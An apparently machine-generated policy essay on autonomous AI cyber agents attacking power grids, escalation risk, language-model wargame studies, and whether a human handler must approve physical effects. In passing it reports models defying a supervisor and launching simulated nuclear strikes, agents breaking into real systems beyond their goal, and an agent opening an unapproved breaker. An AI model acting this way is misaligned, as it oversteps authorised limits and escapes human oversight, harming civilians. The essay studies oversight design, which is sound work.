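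President Trump rejected the intelligence agencies' assessment, blaming the state's "grossly incompetent" officials and saying Iran had "bigger problems than worrying about Minnesota" (quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*). Schneier also noted that the attribution was preliminary and that there seemed to be no real damage. Whatever Trump's reasons, the episode shows how uncertain attribution can hold back escalation, because a leader who doesn't want to retaliate can decline to name the attacker. The American bombing had apparently paused by then, and it had not resumed by 11 August, when Iran threatened more hacking if the bombing resumed (Combs (2026), in *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*).

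Iran's cyberattacks seem to have shifted toward physical harm as the war continued. In November, Political Wire's *Iran’s New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Iran was widening its targets and moving to attacks that cause real-world harm, helped by a better grasp of AI. The October attack on French shop refrigerators fits this description, if France is right about who did it. In this war, escalation has mostly gone from bombing to cyberattacks. In June, DiMolfetta's *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (2026) reported that officials expected the hacking to continue after a peace deal.

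### How well the record fits a power grid

States tend to choose cyberattacks when they want to avoid a war, which helps explain why wars seldom follow. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* describes cyberattacks as a way around deterrence for governments that don't dare to use force and look for something milder. Because past cyberattacks were mostly of this kind, they can't show what would happen if a state used code to cause damage it would otherwise cause with a bomb.

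There are also very few cases of physical damage, and the many cases of spying and deleted files add little evidence about how states respond to it. Suppose none of 270 operations led to armed retaliation. If the operations were independent and equally likely to provoke it, the true rate would probably be below about 1 percent, because a higher rate would have led to retaliation at least once 95 times in 100 (1 − 0.05^(1/270) ≈ 0.011). But if only five of the operations had cut power or broken equipment, the same calculation for those five would rule out only rates above about 45 percent.

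Ukraine is also a poor test of whether cyberattacks lead to escalation. Russia's attacks on its grid in 2015 and 2016 did not lead to a new war, but the two countries were already fighting in eastern Ukraine, and Ukraine was the weaker side. The target in the substation case is a military base whose owner may be stronger and not yet at war.

Secrecy may also do less to prevent escalation than it used to. Lawfare calls Trump's decision to claim credit for the Caracas blackout unprecedented, and notes that officials continued to acknowledge cyber operations publicly during the Iran war. Once a president has claimed credit for a blackout, the victim's government can't easily pretend it was an equipment failure, and may feel it has to respond.

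AI agents could change the pattern further by making attacks cheaper and more numerous. If each attack on machinery had an independent 1 percent chance of provoking armed retaliation, 50 attacks would have about a 39 percent chance of provoking it at least once. The risks probably aren't independent, since a victim that tolerates one blackout may retaliate after several.

### Language models in the role of national leaders

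An AI system could also affect escalation by advising the people who decide whether to escalate. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking language models to play leaders in fictional crises.

In the first well-known study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran fictional countries in scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five showed statistically significant early escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear strikes were rare.

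Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with 214 national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have since been replaced. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power against the others and against itself, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them.

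At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. At least one threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the other country's homeland, in 76 percent. The only game without nuclear use was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

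GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The games also included two of the three routes to escalation besides a leader's choice. Payne programmed random accidents that replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and told only that player about the accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident replaced a less extreme move by GPT-5.2. A check on the final order might have prevented the two accidental wars, but not the one Gemini chose.

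Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better in the same game. Its rates of nuclear use are very high by historical standards, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders have not faced 21 crises designed to be this severe, and a losing side in the game had nobody to protect.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, produced lower numbers. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying details such as the country being advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. Its lead author is the same Benjamin Jensen who studied past cyber operations with Valeriano. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1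 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted whole games, while the 1.9 percent rate is per decision. An average game contained about 31 decisions, two on each of roughly 16 turns. If each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be about 45 percent (1 − 0.981^31). The rest of the gap to 95 percent must come from other differences, such as the deadlines, the models or the way one nuclear threat led to another.

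The benchmark also shows that such advice is unstable. Each model answered every question five times, each time with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. The advice can also depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game in which only one of two countries had nuclear weapons, and gave them the same history in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

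A president who asked such a model for advice only once would therefore learn little about what it would recommend if asked again. Asking several times would at least show that its answers disagree. None of the newer studies compared models with people, so the claim that AI is more warlike than human experts still rests mainly on studies of models from 2024 and earlier.

### Why an agent with a narrow task is different

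The games mostly measure a leader's willingness to escalate, but the agent in the substation case is more likely to escalate by causing a larger effect than anyone intended. Somebody has told it to black out a base, and it decides which passwords, routes and breakers to use, not whether its country should go to war. Even a model that always prefers diplomacy might open breaker 12 because it hasn't understood what the breaker supplies. A model that would threaten a nuclear strike as a fictional president might carry out this task exactly as told.

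Models also behave differently when they are playing a role. In the language experiment, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. High escalation rates in a game may therefore overstate how often a model would escalate if it believed that real people would die. But the agent could mistake a real power grid for an exercise, as Anthropic's models did with real companies in 2026.

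Two results from the games could plausibly apply to cyber agents. The first is GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines, since an agent's authority may expire. If it runs out in an hour and the agent can't reach breaker 7, the agent has a reason to try something more drastic. For the second, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, in which models in a simulation defied a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. A handler's order would be a weak safeguard against an agent that behaved like that.

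The incidents at AISI and Anthropic are better evidence about the substation agent than any of these games, because the models in those incidents had a narrow technical goal and broke into real systems to reach it. Researchers could get even better evidence by giving an agent a simulated grid, blocking its access to the approved breaker and counting how often it opens an unapproved one, with and without a deadline.

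### The flash crash and fast-moving conflicts

Some writers fear that automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other so fast that a conflict would be out of control before anyone understood it. Wilson and Donnelly call such conflicts "flash wars", a name that recalls the "flash crash" on the American stock market.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to an explanation American market regulators published that September, an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth, more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. This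 raised the trading volume, so the program sold more.

Each program was following its instructions, and the damage came from how they interacted. The futures exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. But many shares kept falling for several minutes, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators afterwards introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose price moved too far within five minutes.

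Something similar could happen between two countries whose agents are allowed to retaliate on their own. Suppose each side responds to every blackout it suffers by causing an average of 1.5 blackouts in the other country. Starting from one blackout, the tenth response would cause about 58 (1.5^10), and at 40 seconds per response this would take less than seven minutes. If each side caused only half a blackout on average for each one it suffered, the exchange would end after about two blackouts in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). The average size of a response therefore matters even more than its speed, because it determines whether the exchange grows or ends.

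The comparison with the stock market fails in several ways, however. The futures exchange handled every trade in the contract and could stop everyone at once, but no organisation has the power to pause the agents of two hostile governments. Traders on all sides also wanted the market to keep working, whereas a state may expect its enemy to use a pause to prepare the next attack. Finally, an exchange can reverse a bad trade, but some harm from a cyberattack, such as a death in a hospital, is permanent.

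A trader can sell again in a fraction of a second, but an agent needs access to another substation before it can cause another blackout, and even the fastest run on AISI's best-defended range took more than five hours. This delay makes a flash war less likely, and an automatic exchange of attacks would stop once both sides had used up their prepared footholds. But a state could prepare hundreds of footholds over several years, and Volt Typhoon may have been such an effort.

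Wilson and Donnelly propose "algorithmic circuit breakers", the software equivalent of a trading halt. A state could install one without its enemy's agreement. It could program its AI agents to stop after their first physical effect until a person approves another, while its defensive systems kept running. This wouldn't stop the enemy's attack, but it would stop a runaway exchange, which requires automatic retaliation on both sides.

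## Arguments for and against requiring a handler's consent

An agent that stops after its first physical effect has already caused one blackout. A government also has to decide what the agent needs before that first blackout, and it could adopt any of four rules:

- Approval: a human is in the loop for every physical effect.
- Supervision: a human is only on the loop, able to stop the agent.
- Advance limits: the agent acts alone under pre-delegated authority that fixes the targets, the maximum effect and an end date.
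- Ban: the agent may not cause physical effects at all. It can find the breakers, but a person has to open them.

A rule based on effects can miss accidents, because an agent can't ask permission for an effect it doesn't expect. For example, an agent might restart a controller to read its settings and unintentionally trip the breakers, causing a blackout. An approval requirement or a ban therefore has to cover every command that could reach the machinery, whatever the agent expects the command to do.

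Approval has a lot of support in principle. DiNapoli reports that Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans". Army Cyber Command calls its present work human-in-the-loop, though a daily check-in would not meet the approval rule. Patriot crews supervised the system when it ran in automatic mode in 2003. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to keep up, while leaving the key moral decisions to people.

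Stuxnet and Industroyer operated within limits set in advance. The Army agent that Biddle reported on would have to do the same inside an air-gapped network. No government is publicly known to follow a complete ban, and the proposals that come closest cover only certain targets.

| Rule | Who decides in the substation case | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The handler, or an official above the handler | After the agent reports which breakers it has found | The official never learns about the hospital, or the adversary finds the agent while it waits |
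| Supervision | The agent, unless the handler objects | In the last 40 seconds | The handler needs 65 seconds |
| Advance limits | The officials who picked breakers 4 and 7 | Days earlier | A ceasefire begins, or somebody rewires the substation |
| Ban | The person who sends the commands | At the keyboard | The person copies the agent's suggestion, or mistypes a breaker number |

### The case for consent

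If a patient dies in the blackout, someone should be accountable. Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli cites, campaigns for limits on military robots. He argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed person is accountable for it and had enough time to deliberate. If the handler only supervises the agent, the death could result from a choice that the agent alone made.

The NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security, thought ordinary command could settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In its view, a person can and should answer for how the weapon is built, tested and used, and for how it behaves. By that reasoning, a commander who sends an agent into a power grid would be responsible for any blackout it caused, even if nobody approved the last command.

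Requiring approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Steering control had shifted to another station on the bridge without the crew intending it, which confused them. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Safety investigators then found that the design of the new touch-screen controls made such errors more likely, but nobody who developed or installed them is known to have faced any consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. A handler who approves a blackout relying on the agent's faulty summary would be in the same position.

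But responsibility also affects what people do beforehand. An official who has to sign for breakers 4 and 7 by number has a stronger reason to phone an engineer first than a commander who answers in general for whatever the agent does. The official would have the same reason when signing a day early, so the argument from responsibility counts against supervision and vague advance limits, but gives little reason to prefer last-minute approval to precise advance limits.

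A second argument is that agents make mistakes nobody foresees. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that older systems such as the Patriot follow rules written by engineers, so engineers can trace what happened after an accident. A trained model has no such rules, and its accuracy can drop without warning when its surroundings differ from its training data. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, would do badly in Germany or Russia. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of AI weapons. A foreign substation with old equipment and local labels is one such environment.

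A reviewer who sees only the agent's report will probably repeat any mistakes in it, especially since people tend to accept a machine's advice. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says that a person checking a list of AI-generated targets at speed can do little more than a sanity check. It adds that such checks still catch obvious errors that the AI is bad at recognising, but that these errors are becoming rarer. A reviewer with a separate source of information, such as an engineer who knows the grid, should catch more.

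Separate reviewers also make it less likely that everything goes wrong at once. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* gives the example of Afghan soldiers who turned on American troops. Each attack did damage in one place, but a hacked automated system can fail everywhere.

Suppose a government attacks 50 substations, with a 2 percent chance of picking the wrong breaker at each, or one wrong choice on average. If 50 engineers each make one choice and their mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more wrong choices is less than one in ten million. If 50 copies of one agent make the choices and share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the average is the same, but there is a 2 percent chance that every choice is wrong. Having one tired reviewer approve all 50 requests would not reduce that risk much.

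The third argument is that a person may see a political meaning that the agent misses. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal quoted by DiNapoli, wanted to keep "those who wrestle with ambiguity" involved in the decision. The agent might have data on every device on the network but no information about secret talks that the two governments began that morning.

The handler, like the agent, might not know about the talks. A junior officer could easily understand less about the adversary's politics than a model that has read years of its newspapers. But if the agent can't open the breakers until the handler approves, an official who does know about the talks can prevent the blackout by phoning the handler. If the agent only has to stay within limits set in advance, the official needs a working link to the agent to stop it, and the blackout goes ahead if that link fails. When approval is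 required, a failed link leaves the power on. This is the best reason to require approval shortly before the effect as well as approval of the plan.

### The case against consent

The main concern in The Cipher Brief is that an adversary that lets its machines observe, decide and act without waiting for a person will move at machine speed, faster than a country that keeps a person at the "decide" step. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, concludes that closing the accountability gap requires international commitments that others can verify.

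Nearly all the evidence for the speed argument concerns defence, whereas the side that starts an operation can choose when to act. Mandiant's figures allow a rough estimate of the risk of discovery while an agent waits for consent. If half of all spies are still undetected after 122 days (2,928 hours) and the hourly risk is constant, the chance of discovery during a 90-minute review is about 0.04 percent (1 − 0.5^(1.5/2,928)). An agent waiting next to a control system is probably easier to find than a spy in an office network, but even if the hourly risk were 100 times higher, the chance of discovery during the review would be less than 4 percent.

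The argument that requiring consent would put a country at a disadvantage against its rivals is stronger when it rests on the number of targets than on speed. If each review takes 90 minutes, an attack on 50 substations requires 75 hours of review, or most of a working day for ten people, and a rival without the rule could skip it. But that is a small burden for a government planning to black out 50 substations, and a president would presumably want somebody to study such an attack anyway. When a country has to stop an attack already under way, limits set in advance may be the only practical rule, at least for actions on its own network.

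Another objection is that hurried review adds little. The Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, fires only after an operator certifies the target. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described the job as just pressing a button, at a speed close to the limit of what people can react to. Some writers regard such operators as out of the loop.

In that case the rocket's arrival sets the deadline, but an attacker can make its own agent wait. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants an agent to pause before any high-stakes action and to abort if authorisation doesn't arrive in time. If the handler is distracted, the breakers stay closed, whereas under supervision they would open. The pause doesn't stop a handler from approving without reading. In a planned attack, the delay still has some value because important news may arrive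 in the meantime.

The last objection is that a well-limited agent may do less harm than a tired operator. A person working at three in the morning might type 12 instead of 4, while the agent can check every breaker's serial number against the approved list without getting bored. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they had reported as descending, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

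This is a convincing argument against a complete ban, which would bring back typing errors. It is less convincing against requiring approval, because the list makes the agent safer and ordinary code can enforce it whether or not a person approves the attack. The person can approve the plan in the morning, while rested. There also seems to be no public trial comparing the two on industrial equipment.

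Agents could cause more accidents than human operators despite a lower accident rate, if cheaper attacks led the government to carry out more of them. Suppose operators harm a bystander in 3 percent of attacks and agents in 1 percent. Ten attacks by operators would cause 0.3 accidents on average, while 100 attacks by agents would cause one.

### Rules that vary with the stakes

Most objections to requiring consent are weaker if the agent needs it for only a few actions. Oktenli proposes tying the agent's freedom to the importance of the target and to whether the harm is reversible. An agent could collect sensor data or move without authorisation, but a person would have to authorise a strike that risked irreversible harm near protected civilian infrastructure. At each step, the system could act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. The Cipher Brief piece would also distinguish effects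 that stay contained from those that spread.

Oktenli would enforce the consent requirement outside the model, so that nobody could persuade the agent to ignore it. In the 2025 campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers persuaded the model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. That deception would have been less likely to work against a separate check on the model's commands.

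In the substation case, the agent could explore the network freely but would need approval to open a breaker. But the result depends on who rates the stakes. Suppose the agent rates them, and an outdated diagram labels breaker 12 as a supply for farm pumps. The agent rates opening it as unimportant, and as reversible because an engineer can close it again. It opens the breaker without asking, and the whole district loses power, including the hospital.

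Under Oktenli's safeguard, the decision goes back to a person if trust in the agent's inputs drops or if the proposed action doesn't match the agent's own assessment. Neither happens here, because the diagram looks genuine and the action matches the agent's mistaken assessment.

Small error rates also add up. If a dozen of the agent's 3,600 actions are important and it misjudges each of them 5 percent of the time, the chance that it misses at least one is 46 percent (1 − 0.95^12), assuming the mistakes are independent. But if a more cautious agent also flagged 1 percent of the harmless actions, it would send about 36 needless requests, which would take six hours to review at ten minutes each.

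Oktenli also warns that steps that look harmless can together cause serious harm. An agent might silence an alarm, change a relay setting and restart a controller. An engineer could reverse any one of these steps in minutes, but together they could leave a transformer unprotected at the wrong moment.

A cruder rule would avoid many of these problems. People would rate the equipment before launch, and the agent would need approval for every command to an industrial controller or an unrated machine. The handler would get some pointless requests, but the agent could no longer lower the level of approval required by misjudging the harm. The rule would still miss damage caused through ordinary computers, as when NotPetya stopped cargo terminals without sending commands to their cranes.

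### Why "in the loop" makes a poor legal standard

A legislature that wanted to require approval might write that a human must be "in the loop". A 2024 White House framework used that phrase when it prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

DiNapoli thinks the phrase "human in the loop" is too weak to serve as a standard, because people can draw the loop wherever they like. James Baker, a legal scholar whom DiNapoli cites, argues that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. On that reading, no agent could ever break a law that requires a human in the loop.

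DiNapoli also cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles for humans in automated decisions. These include correcting errors, slowing the machine down, and being a "warm body", whose presence preserves a human job. DiNapoli argues that a warm body is as much in the loop as someone who corrects errors.

DiNapoli also objects that focusing on the loop draws attention away from designers and trainers, as it did after the McCain collision, and that this focus describes people by their position relative to a machine, although war is a human activity and AI is only a tool in it. The objection about designers seems more important for a cyber agent, since they decide what the agent reports and what it does if nobody answers. The other objection is mostly about emphasis and would be hard to turn into a legal test.

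The alternative is meaningful human control, which DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies to targeting, though in a disjointed way. But that phrase is also vague, and two governments could claim to meet the standard while allowing their agents very different amounts of freedom.

A statute could avoid both phrases by forbidding an agent from sending any command to civilian power equipment until a named official has seen the equipment's own records and approved that command. An inspector could check compliance against a log. The law would separately have to require testing of the agent, because a rule about the final command can't fix a misleading display.

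### A ban agreed with China

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, propose in the Foreign Affairs article *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026) that the United States and China ban autonomous cyberattacks on power, water, hospitals and nuclear sites. According to IAPS's summary, *In Foreign Affairs*, they argue that autonomous cyber agents are a new category of threat that existing law was not designed for.

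The ban would cover the substation, but its effect depends on how "autonomous" is defined. If an attack stops being autonomous once a person approves it, the proposal only requires a person's approval for attacks on four kinds of target. If the ban covers any attack that an agent carries out, no agent could open the breakers, even with a person's approval.

Two experts in a long-running US-China dialogue made related proposals in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. "Initiate" is ambiguous, since a handler who launches an agent has arguably initiated an attack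 even if the agent chooses the details hours later. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on something much less specific than requiring a handler's consent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will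 work and describes it as covering "major" decisions. That might not include causing a two-hour blackout at one base.

Compliance would be hard to check. An investigator at a substation can see that the breakers opened, but not whether someone abroad approved the attack first. A country that broke the rule could add a record of approval afterwards. TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes a proposal by Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, to monitor the activity of AI agents in real time under a joint framework. That might help against criminals, but neither the US nor the Chinese military is likely to let the other watch its agents. A ban on attacking such sites by any means would be easier to check, because investigators would only need to identify the attacker, but it would be harder to agree on.

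Sceptics say any deal would bind the United States more than China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concedes that Beijing has a poor record on earlier promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but it argues that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. This argument is weaker for cyber agents, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes them. A better reply is that requiring approval would hinder a planned attack so little that the United States could adopt the rule whatever China does.

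Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot reasonably deliver red lines on AI cyber operations. The US and China did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards such steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that reduce secrecy between rivals, and notes that they lack enforcement or verification.

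A channel could still help after a mistake. If the agent opened breaker 12 against its orders, Washington could call and say so before the other side treated the blackout as deliberate, but only if someone answered. Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, notes Carla Freeman, a China scholar cited by AsiaOne. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A commander whose base had just lost power might have to respond much sooner.
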